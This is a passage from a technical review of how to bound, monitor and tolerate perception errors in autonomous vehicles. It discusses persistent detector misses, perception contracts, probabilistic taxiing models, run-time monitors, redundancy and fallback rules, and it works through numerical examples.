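A formula that derives the probability of an error run from the single-frame error rate is valid only for particular conditions. For example, rain may cause several position errors in a row that would be unlikely in dry weather. *The missing link* therefore uses a separate formula for each condition in its safety argument.

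#### What trackers assume

Standard probabilistic trackers also treat missed detections as independent, which Motro and Ghosh call unrealistic. In the example with the distant car, suppose the tracker assigns a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists, and the detector normally misses it in 5 percent of frames. After three misses in a row, a standard tracker lowers that probability to 11 percent. Motro and Ghosh give each object a hidden property, whether the detector can currently find it, and let this property persist from frame to frame. With their settings, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent.

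One study tested a tracker that accounts for persistent detector errors on 10 KITTI recordings with 281 vehicles, using three detection systems. Accounting for persistent misses improved a standard tracking score by 0.2 to 1.3 points out of 100, while accounting for persistent false positives improved it by 5 to 14 points. The small improvement for misses is weak evidence that long, unexplained misses were rare in these recordings. But the tracker already accounted for occlusion separately, and a score averaged over all vehicles would hardly change if the detector missed one of them for several seconds.

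### Why deadline misses are easier to limit

Deadline misses also cluster, because a late job can delay the next one. They can depend on the scene too, because some software takes longer in heavy traffic. One could argue that detector errors pose no new problem, since real-time engineers have already derived bounds for errors with both properties.

Clustering alone does not rule out a bound. The scheduling analysis covers the worst cluster of deadline misses, because execution times and periods limit how much work can arrive in a given time. The processor clears the backlog at a known rate, which also limits how long a burst of misses can last.

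A designer can manage the dependence on the scene by limiting how many objects a program processes per frame, or by aborting a job that exceeds its time budget.

An error run has no comparable budget. It lasts as long as its cause, such as a bank of fog, a lorry blocking the view or a vehicle shape missing from the training data. An engineer could use geometry to calculate how long a lorry can hide a stopped car at a given speed, but would still have to assume that the network recognises the car once it is in full view. Only tests can support this assumption, and they need many separate encounters because the frames of a single approach are so similar.

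The scene also affects detector errors and software timing errors differently. Rain can make a detector miss more frames and also make the road slippery, so the car may face longer runs of errors when it can tolerate fewer misses. However, a slippery road does not increase the worst-case execution time of the braking software.

Finally, a designer has more control over deadline misses than over detector errors. The designer can choose a faster processor or run fewer tasks, and an analyst can recalculate the bound on misses before the vehicle drives. Training the detector on more images may lower its average error rate, but nobody can calculate in advance how much shorter its longest run of errors will be.

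## Bounding the size or probability of errors instead of counting them

A window bound on detector errors requires a limit on how long errors last, and measurements of real detectors do not provide one. Several research groups avoid counting errors. Some limit how far each output may be from the truth, while others estimate how likely each wrong output is and calculate the probability of an accident.

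### Wrong values in the lane example

In the earlier lane example, the car is safe while its deviation x from the lane centre stays between −1.5 and 1.5, and a missed deadline under the zero policy lets x grow by 10 percent. If perception instead reports x + e, where e is the error, the controller acts on the wrong value:

x' = 1.1x − 0.6(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.6e

Suppose x = 1 and e = −2. The software places the car at −1, on the other side of the centre, and steers it further from the centre. The deviation rises to 1.7, beyond the limit of 1.5, whereas a missed deadline would have raised it only to 1.1. An error of −10 would raise it to 6.5. A bound such as "at most 1 error in any 1,000 frames" therefore cannot guarantee on its own that the car stays within the limit, because the one permitted error can have any size.

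A limit on the size of errors can work without a count. If no error is larger than 1.25, then for every x in the safe range

|x'| ≤ 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.5,

so the car never leaves that range. Perception can be wrong in every frame, and always in the same direction. It makes no difference whether errors are independent or last for minutes.

However, a missed detection is a large error. In the braking scenario, if the tracker loses a stopped car 8 metres ahead, the planner receives the maximum detection range instead of the car's distance, which is wrong by more than 100 metres. A limit on error size can therefore cover a detector that places a car slightly too far away, but not one that fails to report it.

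### Estimation errors in reachable sets

Xu and colleagues extend their reachable-set method from missed deadlines to neural networks that estimate a vehicle's state. They assume each estimate lies within a fixed percentage of the true value. If that percentage is 20, a car 1 metre from the lane centre could appear to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 metres away.

At each step, the analysis multiplies the largest possible value of each quantity by its error rate to bound its error. It then calculates how much these errors could change the controller's command and enlarges the next reachable set accordingly. In the lane example, with an error rate of 20 percent, the deviation shrinks at each step to at most 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.62 times its previous value, instead of 0.5 times.

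Xu and colleagues measure the result by the largest diameter of any reachable set, which is the greatest distance between two states that are possible at the same time. The designer chooses a limit for this diameter. The right limit depends on the surroundings, since uncertainty that is harmless on a wide road can be dangerous on a narrow one.

The calculation proves that the vehicle stays within the calculated sets if every estimate stays within its error rate, but the error rates come from test data. In one case study, Xu and colleagues trained six versions of Dist-YOLO, a network that detects objects and estimates their distance, on KITTI traffic images. The average distance error ranged from 42.5 percent for the smallest version to 21.1 percent for the largest, which needs about 21 times as much computation as the smallest.

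The analysis uses these averages as if they were upper limits, so the proof does not cover errors larger than the average. An average from KITTI also does not limit the errors in fog or at night. Even with these optimistic figures, some of the calculated trajectories diverged, and Xu and colleagues found it less meaningful to label the results safe or unsafe.

A percentage bound also assumes that the estimate is exact when the true value is zero. If a car is 5 centimetres from the lane centre, a 20 percent bound allows an error of only 1 centimetre, which is implausibly small for a camera-based network. The method also works with a fixed limit, such as 10 centimetres, which would be the more cautious choice for lane position.

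#### Which estimates need the most accuracy

When several networks share a processor, the designer must decide which of them gets the most computing power. Xu and colleagues add an error to one estimated quantity at a time and calculate the sensitivity, which is how much the error increases the largest singular value of the matrix that describes the controlled vehicle. This value is the most that the matrix can stretch any state in one step. They then choose the combination of networks that minimises the sum of error rate times sensitivity within the available computing power.

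They tested this idea on a simulated racing car that has to stay in the middle of a track of varying width. Three networks estimate the track width, the car's sideways position and its orientation from LiDAR data. The sensitivities were 5.62 for width, 5.62 for position and 5.28 for orientation. Each combination of networks drove from 21 starting positions for 12 seconds. The table shows some of the results, with network sizes in kilobytes:

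| Width network | Position network | Orientation network | Total size | Average deviation from the ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 192 | 24 | 408 | 0.0518 |
| 66 | 24 | 24 | 114 | 0.0531 |
| 192 | 24 | 24 | 240 | 0.0625 |
| 24 | 192 | 192 | 408 | 0.0686 |
| 192 | 24 | 192 | 408 | 0.0736 |
| 24 | 66 | 24 | 114 | 0.0919 |
| 24 | 24 | 66 | 114 | 0.1494 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a small budget distributed well can outperform a large one distributed badly, and the table supports this. But the sensitivities explain only part of the pattern. Width and position have the same sensitivity, yet the 66-kilobyte network reduced the deviation far more when it estimated width than when it estimated position.

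A more accurate network could make the car drive worse. With the other two networks unchanged, replacing the 66-kilobyte width network with the 192-kilobyte one raised the average deviation from 0.0531 to 0.0625, even though the larger network's mean squared error was about nine times lower. A smaller error limit never worsens the proven bound, but it does not guarantee that the car will follow its path more closely.

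#### A quick estimate or an accurate one

Greater accuracy can also make deadlines harder to meet. Xu and colleagues simulated a racing car that brakes to a stop using two networks. A small network in the car takes 0.02 seconds and has an error of about 43 percent. A large one in a remote data centre has an error of about 21 percent, but takes 0.1 seconds plus 0.1 seconds for data transmission.

They ran 500 simulations for each strategy. The average deviation from the ideal trajectory was 113.6 with the small network alone, 41.0 with the large one alone, and 27.4 when the controller combined both. With other settings and a fast enough connection, the large network alone did best. These averages don't limit how large a deviation can be. The errors themselves have no size limit either, because the simulation drew them from a normal distribution, which has no largest value.

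### Perception contracts

An error limit does not have to be the same in every situation. A perception contract lists, for each true state of the vehicle, all the outputs that perception may return. According to the definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, it has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: if the vehicle is in a safe state and perception returns any of the listed outputs, the next state is also safe.
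- Conformance: the actual network returns only listed outputs, in all environmental conditions that the contract covers.

In the lane example, the correctness condition alone determines the largest possible contract. The next deviation is 1.1x − 0.6 times the estimate, and it must lie between −1.5 and 1.5:

| True deviation | Permitted estimates | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 to 2.50 | −2.50 to 2.50 |
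| 1 | −0.67 to 4.33 | −1.67 to 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 to 5.25 | −1.25 to 3.75 |

The uniform limit of 1.25 comes from the edge of the safe range, where underestimating the car's deviation is most dangerous. Elsewhere the contract allows larger errors, and it allows overestimates more readily than underestimates. Like the uniform limit, the contract covers every sequence of errors, however long.

#### Deriving the contract from the safety requirement

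The same principle works for a real lane-keeping network. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, studied LaneNet, which finds lane markings in camera images. The software uses its output to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network on simulated images and record its estimates together with the true values.
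2. Divide the possible states into regions, and fit a linear function in each that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values.
3. Calculate the largest set of estimates around each typical one for which the controller still keeps the car safe.
4. Replace the network with these sets, and check the result with CBMC, a tool that analyses program code.
5. Measure how often the network's actual estimates fall within the sets.

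Like the limit for the braking car, these sets come from the safety requirement, and a designer can prove that they are safe without analysing the network. Engineers can also read the network's usual errors from the linear functions, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left.

In the last step, Hsieh and colleagues measure how often the network's estimates fall within the sets. They do not try to prove that the estimates always do, because nobody can specify mathematically how an image depends on lighting, road surface and weather. More than 90 percent of the estimates fell within the sets in some conditions, but the match was poor in other parts of the state space. They attribute the poor match to the strict safety requirement they used. They suggest using such results to find the network's weak spots and to define the operational design domain.

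Even a 90 percent match leaves one estimate in ten outside the proof, and these estimates may all occur in a row. The percentage also applies only to the simulated roads and lighting. The model assumes that environmental conditions stay constant during a drive, so it does not cover a car that enters a tunnel.

#### Using a contract while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which the car doesn't know while driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore works backwards from the network's current output to the true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. For example, if the network reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead, but in fog could give the same output for a vehicle as close as 20 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 20 metres.

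The paper proves that this correction keeps the car safe if the network conforms to the contract and if a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in all less dangerous ones. The second assumption is reasonable for braking but harder to satisfy for steering. Suppose the possible states include one near the left edge of the lane and one near the right edge, with the car slightly further from the edge in the second. The second state is less dangerous, but a sharp right turn that is safe in the first would take the car out of its lane in the second.

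The set of possible states comes from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated runs on the same input give different results. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state in 91.2 percent of cases.

They then simulated 54 cruise-control scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With YOLO and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and trips took only 2.8 percent longer on average.

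In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, so the safety theorem did not apply. Failures also depended on the steering controller. One failed in 9 of its 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 3, and the simplest in none. Since 8.8 percent of the test data violated the contract, the true state was probably also outside the set in some of the 33 successful scenarios. If so, their safety was partly due to margins that are not part of the theorem.

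False negatives are a problem for this approach too. If the detector sometimes misses a car at 20 metres in fog, "no vehicle" is a possible output for that state, so the controller has to treat every apparently empty road in fog as if there were a car 20 metres ahead. A contract that covers missed detections therefore either makes the car so cautious that it can hardly drive or has to use information from more than one frame.

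### Turning a confusion matrix into a probability of failure

A probabilistic model can include errors of any size, as long as someone can estimate how often they occur. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

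The researchers divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images. A confusion matrix records how often the network reports each class for each true class. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
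| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws a reported distance and heading at random, with probabilities that depend on the true distance and heading. The controller then steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next position. The program PRISM calculates the probability of failure over a given number of steps, and takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

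We can work out the first two steps by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. With a probability of about 27 percent, it wrongly turns right, usually because TaxiNet estimates that it is heading left. A second right turn would then take its heading past 35 degrees. The probability of this second wrong turn is 3.7 percent, so the probability that the aircraft fails in this way within two steps is about 1 percent.

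#### What the model assumes about consecutive frames

The multiplication is valid only if the second error is independent of the first. The Markov chain's state includes only the aircraft's true position and heading, not whether the last estimate was wrong or why.

A shadow on the taxiway could make the aircraft appear to be heading left whether it is actually heading straight or right, so these two mistakes would tend to occur together. If errors in heading and in distance each persist as strongly as the confusion matrices allow, the probability of two wrong right turns rises from 1 percent to about 3.6 percent. The matrices are the same in both cases because they record how often errors occur, but not in which order. Over longer periods, the difference could be much larger, as it was for the detector with persistent misses.

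The same assumption affects the system's run-time check. The researchers used the activity of neurons inside TaxiNet to derive rules that indicate when a large error is likely. About 82 percent of the images passed the check, and the heading was correct for 76 percent of these, compared with 70 percent without the check. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the model, the check reduced the probability of failure, and the system very rarely aborted.

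If each image independently has a 17.9 percent chance of failing the check, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But consecutive images are very similar, so if low sun causes the first failure, the other nine images will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where all ten images always give the same result, the system would abort in 17.9 percent of ten-image attempts.

#### How certain the percentages are

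Because all the probabilities are estimates from a sample, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent. This took much more computing time, and they could analyse only four steps within a two-hour limit.

They also left out every error that did not occur in the data. TaxiNet never reported "right" for an aircraft heading left in 2,101 images, but the error is still possible. Even if the images were independent, the error's true probability could be as high as 0.14 percent at a confidence level of 95 percent. For a rare but dangerous error, the difference between 0 and 0.14 percent per frame may determine whether the system is acceptable.

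The study states that its results hold only if the images are independent samples of what the camera will see in operation and the distribution of those images does not change. If an airport has different markings, or it snows, the confusion matrix may no longer apply, and nothing in the model would show this. A perception contract has a similar weakness, but an engineer can check from recorded data whether a particular output violated it. An estimated probability does not allow this check, because a single wrong output cannot contradict it unless the probability is zero.

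### Choosing actions that are safe for several possible states

A network can also report several possible states instead of one. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tried this on a similar taxiing task, with a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's scores into sets of states that contain the true state with a chosen probability.

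In a common version of this method, the designer runs the network on calibration images with known states and records the score it gives the true state in each image. The designer then chooses a threshold that, for example, 95 percent of these scores reach. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score reaches the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with at least 95 percent probability. This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor network produces larger sets.

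A filter called a shield then restricts the robot's actions. For each state and action, the designer calculates the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next five steps, assuming perfect perception. The shield permits an action only if this probability is below a threshold for every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the robot is "stuck" and needs a fallback, such as stopping or alerting a person.

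In most settings, the robot failed less often than with a shield that relied on a single estimate. But a higher hit rate requires larger sets, and fewer actions are safe for all the states in a larger set. With a hit rate of 95 percent, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than without conformal prediction. At 99 and 99.5 percent, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

Scarbro and colleagues describe the permitted actions as locally safe but leave the proof to future work. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but the shield influences where the robot goes and therefore which images it sees, so the 95 percent guarantee may not hold for those images. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in use and repeating the process, but they have not yet tested this.

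They prove an upper bound on the failure probability for a robot that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield permits actions with a failure probability of up to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their tests, and 30 steps, this bound is 96 percent. The actual probability may be far lower, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

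The hit rate is also an average over all images. If 10 percent of the calibration images show rain, the sets could be right in every dry image and in only half of the rainy ones, and the hit rate would still be 95 percent. On a drive entirely in rain, half of the sets would be wrong. The guarantee for a single image also does not limit how many wrong sets can occur in a row. To calculate failure rates over 30 steps, Scarbro and colleagues again use a confusion matrix and draw each set independently of earlier errors.

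### Small errors always, large errors rarely

A camera-based estimate is usually slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong. A single size limit has to cover the worst error, and a simple count gives a deviation of a few centimetres the same weight as a missed car. A combined bound would limit every error to at most s, except that up to e errors in any k consecutive frames could be larger, but never larger than L.

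The lane example shows how a proof could work. Let s = 0.5 and L = 1.6, and allow at most 1 large error in any 2 consecutive frames. Suppose the deviation is at most 1.04 after a frame with a small error and at most 1.48 after one with a large error. Then both limits also hold one step later:

- After a small error, the deviation is at most 0.5 × 1.48 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.04.
- After a large error, it is at most 0.5 × 1.04 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.48, because the frame before must have had a small error.

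The car's deviation starts at no more than 1, so it always stays below 1.5. This calculation is the same as the reachable-set calculation for missed deadlines, except that a large error replaces a miss and every step allows for small errors. If two large errors could occur in a row, the deviation could rise from 1 to 1.46 and then to 1.69.

The combined bound permits errors of 1.6 in every second frame, whereas a size limit alone would permit only 1.25. Making large errors rarer than that raises the permitted size very little, because a single error of more than 1.67 can take the car from a deviation of 1 past its limit, even if it is the only large error in the drive. The proof therefore requires all the numbers, including the largest possible size of a rare error.

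For a missed car, this size has to come from something other than the detector. In the braking scenario, it came from the vehicle, which accelerated by at most 1 m/s² however wrong the reported distance was. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limit of 18 misses in 150 frames is in effect a combined bound with s = 0, since the planner receives the exact distance in every frame without a miss. They also consider a limited speed error, which would make s larger than zero for speed.

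Other research has also combined small and large errors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) considers a system in which all sensors are slightly noisy and an attacker controls at most k of them. Given enough measurements, the paper's algorithm estimates the system's state almost as accurately as the noise allows, with high probability. The limit k applies to sensors instead of frames, and the result concerns the accuracy of the estimate, not the safety of a vehicle.

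*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) describes a method that comes closer to addressing intermittent errors. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single value and may have brief faults, as when a satellite navigation receiver gives wrong positions in a tunnel. The method uses a model of these faults to distinguish them from attacks. It needs several sensors that measure the same quantity, and it does not cover permanent faults.

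Xu and colleagues have tools for both parts of a combined bound, an automaton for misses and reachable sets for estimation errors, but have so far applied them separately. They call the analysis of several simultaneous imperfections an open challenge. For a learned detector, such an analysis would also need evidence for the count of large errors, which is as hard to obtain as before because detector errors persist over time.

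## Detecting errors while driving and falling back

A combined bound still needs a limit on how often large errors occur, and nobody can derive one for a learned detector in advance. A run-time monitor, a program that checks the detector's output while the car drives, could supply the limit instead. If the monitor flags a frame as suspect, the vehicle discards the frame and continues as if it had never arrived. The silent error becomes an omission, which the software detects just as it detects a missed deadline. The designer can decide beforehand what the vehicle does after an omission, such as holding the last command, and when it has to slow down or stop.

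### The precedent: soft errors in hardware

Engineers already treat soft errors this way. Liang and colleagues consider two methods of detecting them. The processor can run a task twice and compare the results, which they assume catches every error. Or the program can check itself, for example for instructions that run in the wrong order, which they assume catches 70 percent of errors. After detecting an error, the processor runs the task again. The correct result may then be late, and the controller holds its last command in the meantime.

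In their example, a controller needs 1 time unit in every 10, and three other tasks can take up 8 of the 10. Running the controller twice to check for errors fills the remaining 2 units. A third run, after an error, brings the total to 11, so the job misses its deadline. The designer would have to leave out the check under a hard deadline, but can include it if the controller may miss up to 2 deadlines in any 10.

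The proof first limits the number of misses that the repeated runs can cause:

misses in any k jobs ≤ N × ⌈W / G⌉

Here N is the largest number of deadlines that one error can make the task miss, W is the period during which an error can affect the k jobs, and G is the shortest time between two errors. The brackets mean rounding up. A control analysis then shows that the controller remains stable under the resulting patterns of met and missed deadlines.

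This stability proof covers only detected errors. Liang and colleagues also calculate the error coverage, which is the probability that a soft error is either detected or strikes while the processor is idle. In the example, the check raises coverage from 20 to just 30 percent because the other three tasks remain unchecked. In a larger test with driver-assistance software, the best coverage was 46 percent on four processors and 76 percent on five, with all execution times halved to make the tasks fit.

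The method suits soft errors because they are rare and brief. Liang and colleagues assume at most one per hyper-period, the time after which the tasks' start times repeat. But during a detector's error run, G is a single frame. With one job per frame, the formula allows all k jobs to miss their deadlines, so the bound rules nothing out. Repeating the computation doesn't help with a learned detector either, so the monitor needs other evidence.

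### What the monitor misses

Suppose a detector is wrong in 5 percent of frames. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the wrong frames and also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. For 10,000 frames, this gives:

| | Flagged and discarded | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 450 | 50 |
| Correct frames | 475 | 9,025 |
| All frames | 925 | 9,075 |

The vehicle discards 9.25 percent of frames, and more than half of the discarded frames are correct. Silent errors fall from 5 to 0.5 percent of frames, which at ten frames per second is an average of one every 20 seconds.

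One silent error every 20 seconds would be harmless for the braking car, but the errors may not be spread out. Consider again the detector whose error runs last 20 frames on average, with a new run every 40 seconds. A monitor can reach the same catch rate of 90 percent in very different ways:

- It catches each wrong frame with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. A typical run then contains 18 flagged frames and 2 silent ones, and the probability that 24 given wrong frames all stay silent is 10⁻²⁴.
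- It catches nine out of ten runs completely and misses the tenth from beginning to end. A silent run of 24 or more frames then occurs about every 22 minutes.

A real monitor probably resembles the second case more than the first, because, like the detector, it processes a series of nearly identical images.

### Monitors for learned detectors

*TRIM* presents a monitor that uses the internal activity of a LiDAR detector, CenterPoint. For each frame, the monitor calculates five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for every channel in selected layers of the network. A second, small network uses the statistics from four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

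The researchers tested the monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 15.25 percent contained such a miss. They measured how often it gives a frame with a miss a higher score than a frame without one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it used one frame at a time. The detector's own confidence reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the highest confidence score in the frame.

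A designer can make the monitor stricter by lowering its alarm threshold. The first two columns below show the published results, and the others follow from the share of wrong frames in the test:

| Wrong frames caught | Correct frames flagged | All frames discarded | Frames silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 54.7% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 1.5% |
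| 95% | 75.9% | 78.8% | 0.8% |

To catch 90 percent of wrong frames, the monitor flags 64.2 percent of the correct ones, compared with the 5 percent assumed in the example above. A car can hardly drive if it discards two thirds of its frames. When set to catch 99 percent of wrong frames, every version of the monitor flagged more than 90 percent of the correct ones. The paper recommends using the monitor to supplement other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

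The monitor also doesn't indicate which object is missing, so the car can only respond with general caution. An early warning would give it more time to respond. A version of the monitor that predicts misses 1.5 seconds ahead scored 0.687, close to its score of 0.692 for the current frame. But the paper acknowledges that persistent errors may explain part of this result. If the detector has already lost an object and will not find it again soon, recognising the current error is enough to predict the later one.

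The fuzzy monitor by Salvi and colleagues uses the driving conditions instead of the detector's activity. It groups images by weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and learns for each group whether the detector is reliable. An engineer can read the resulting rules. With YOLOv5 as the detector, the monitor found ten groups and classed two as unreliable. One of the two consists of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the operational design domain, then tested how well the monitor finds the remaining errors.

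According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than comparable monitors did while keeping the detector available. The results for hazardous misses of a stopped car contradict the safety claim. The fuzzy monitor flagged none of these misses, while a monitor that guessed at random flagged some. The fuzzy monitor did raise by far the fewest needless alarms, on 3.2 percent of images, compared with 43 percent for guessing. A neural network caught most of the hazardous misses but raised needless alarms on 77 percent of images.

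Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain once they had excluded the unreliable conditions. This is plausible, since only about a dozen test images contained a hazardous miss, but that is too few to show that any monitor is better than another. The published shares of caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38 to 0.57 percent of images. The test used single images, so it can't show how long silent runs last.

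An earlier approach compares several perception components. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) record in a diagnostic graph which tests apply to which outputs, for example whether the camera and the LiDAR detect the same obstacles. An algorithm then searches for the smallest set of faults that explains all test results. They tested it on Apollo in a simulator, where it usually took less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough warning for the car to stop before an accident.

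If two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, if B and C agree and A disagrees with both, the explanation with the fewest faults is that A is wrong. Antonante and colleagues prove how many simultaneous faults such a system can identify, which depends on its redundancy. But if B and C have both missed a stopped car that A has detected, the explanation with the fewest faults is still that A is wrong, so the system would discard the only correct output. If all three miss the car, their outputs agree and the system detects no fault. Antonante and colleagues also describe probabilistic and learned versions of the algorithm, which could account for some faults tending to occur together.

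### A verifiable check beside the network

A second copy of the same detector makes the same mistakes, so a useful second channel has to work differently. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines Apollo's learned perception with a simpler program that groups LiDAR points into obstacles. The program detects that something is there, but not whether it is a car or a pedestrian. Engineers can analyse this program completely, which they can't do for a neural network.

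The design separates a mission layer, which drives the car to its destination, from a safety layer, which only has to bring it to a safe state. For each program in the safety layer, the designer lists what it can do, what it guarantees, and under what constraints. If the safety layer detects a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, it overrides the mission layer. It must also check its constraints while driving and respond if they no longer hold. In simulations of missed obstacles, the car behaved safely within these constraints.

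As long as the simpler program reports the obstacle, it doesn't matter whether the network misses it for 3 frames or 300, so the engineer can make the safety argument without proving a bound on the network's errors. Unlike a monitor that only raises an alarm, the simpler program also provides the obstacle's position.

The guarantee covers only the existence of obstacles within the program's constraints. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the woman throughout, so a check for missing obstacles would not have caught its error. LiDAR can also fail for both channels at once, for example when a black surface reflects too little light. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding sensors to cover such gaps.

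### Several networks and a vote

*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs up to three different networks in parallel. When three are running, a voter accepts the majority result. When two are running, it accepts a result only if both agree, and otherwise makes no decision.

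Let p be the probability that one network is wrong, and α the probability that another is also wrong when the first one is. The paper cites a formula for the probability that at least two of three are wrong:

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p = p(3α − 2α²)

If the errors are independent, α equals p. For p = 5 percent, the formula gives the last column of the table. The columns for two networks follow from the same definitions. All columns assume that two wrong networks agree with each other, as they always do when both miss the same object.

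| α | Two networks: silently wrong | Two networks: no decision | Three networks: silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

At α = 0.5, a vote among three networks is no better than one network alone, and at 0.8 it is slightly worse. The networks may differ in design, but they process the same scenes and were often trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between the errors of different versions.

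In this calculation, two networks are silently wrong less often than three because the voter makes no decision whenever the two disagree. The paper also finds that two versions can be more reliable than three. But this counts a missing decision as safe because the next attempt is expected to succeed. If one network misses a car for 20 frames and the other finds it, the voter makes no decision for two seconds, and the vehicle needs a safe response throughout.

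Rejuvenation means restarting the networks one at a time and reloading them from a protected copy. This removes corrupted data and the effects of some cyberattacks. However, it doesn't correct a weakness a network acquired in training, because the reloaded network has the same weights. Wen and colleagues also assume that the voter and the restart mechanism never fail.

### Decision rules that tolerate errors

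Some perception errors don't change a decision. To overtake an obstacle, a car has to detect that something blocks its lane, but it doesn't have to identify it as a tyre or a bin. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein (2024) express such decisions as logical conditions on a grid of cells around the car. The condition "there is an obstacle ahead" is true if the software reports any kind of obstacle in any relevant cell, so it tolerates many missed cells and wrong classes. The condition "the oncoming lane is free" is more sensitive to errors because hundreds of reports about pedestrians, cars and motorcycles must be right.

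Replacing a condition with one that is equivalent in the real world can make it less sensitive to errors. Suppose 10 cells are relevant, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting an obstacle. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 9.6 percent. If every real obstacle covers at least two neighbouring cells, the car can require reports from two neighbouring cells instead of one. If the 10 cells form a two-by-five grid, this lowers the chance of a false obstacle to at most 0.13 percent.

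The stricter condition also makes it easier to miss a real obstacle. To balance the two kinds of error, Fränzle and Hein describe a method that limits the rate of wrongly permitted manoeuvres and, within that limit, permits as many safe ones as possible. However, the 0.13 percent figure holds only if errors in neighbouring cells are independent. A reflection that covers two cells satisfies the stricter condition as easily as the original condition. If the detector misses a motorcycle in every cell, combining the cells cannot reveal it.

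### What a fallback can enforce

A fallback can enforce a limit on errors even if nobody can prove that limit in advance. In *Verification and Schedulability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Yi-Ting Hsieh (2022) describes a monitor that counts faults in a system's input. The method builds on *Efficient System Verification with Multiple Weakly-Hard Constraints for Runtime Monitoring* by Wu, Bai and colleagues, and works in two stages:

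1. Before the vehicle drives, the designer uses a model to determine which window bounds keep it safe. There are 210 bounds with windows of up to 20 events, but at most 40 need checking, because some results imply others. For example, if the vehicle is safe with at most 3 faults in any 4 events, it is also safe with at most 3 in any 5.
2. During operation, the monitor counts the faults in recent events. If the count exceeds what the safe bounds allow, the vehicle switches to a safe mode, such as slowing down or stopping.

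One of Hsieh's examples is a car that relies on periodic radio messages from other vehicles. Nobody can guarantee how many messages the network will lose, but the car can detect each missing message. A learned detector's errors are just as unpredictable, and the monitor can count only those it identifies.

The simplest rule is to start the fallback after n flagged frames in a row. In normal operation, the vehicle then never has to handle more than n consecutive flagged frames. This is a true consecutive bound, and it holds however poor the detector is. But it applies to flagged frames, not to errors. Write F for a flagged error and S for a silent one:

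F F S F F S F F S

The detector is wrong in every frame, but a rule with n = 3 never starts the fallback, because each error the monitor misses resets the count. Counting flagged frames within a window avoids this. With a limit of 2 flagged frames in any 5, the fallback would start at the fourth frame. No counting rule helps if the monitor misses every error in the run.

A small n limits the flagged errors more strictly but causes more needless fallbacks. The table shows the average time between them at ten frames per second, if the detector is always correct and false alarms are independent:

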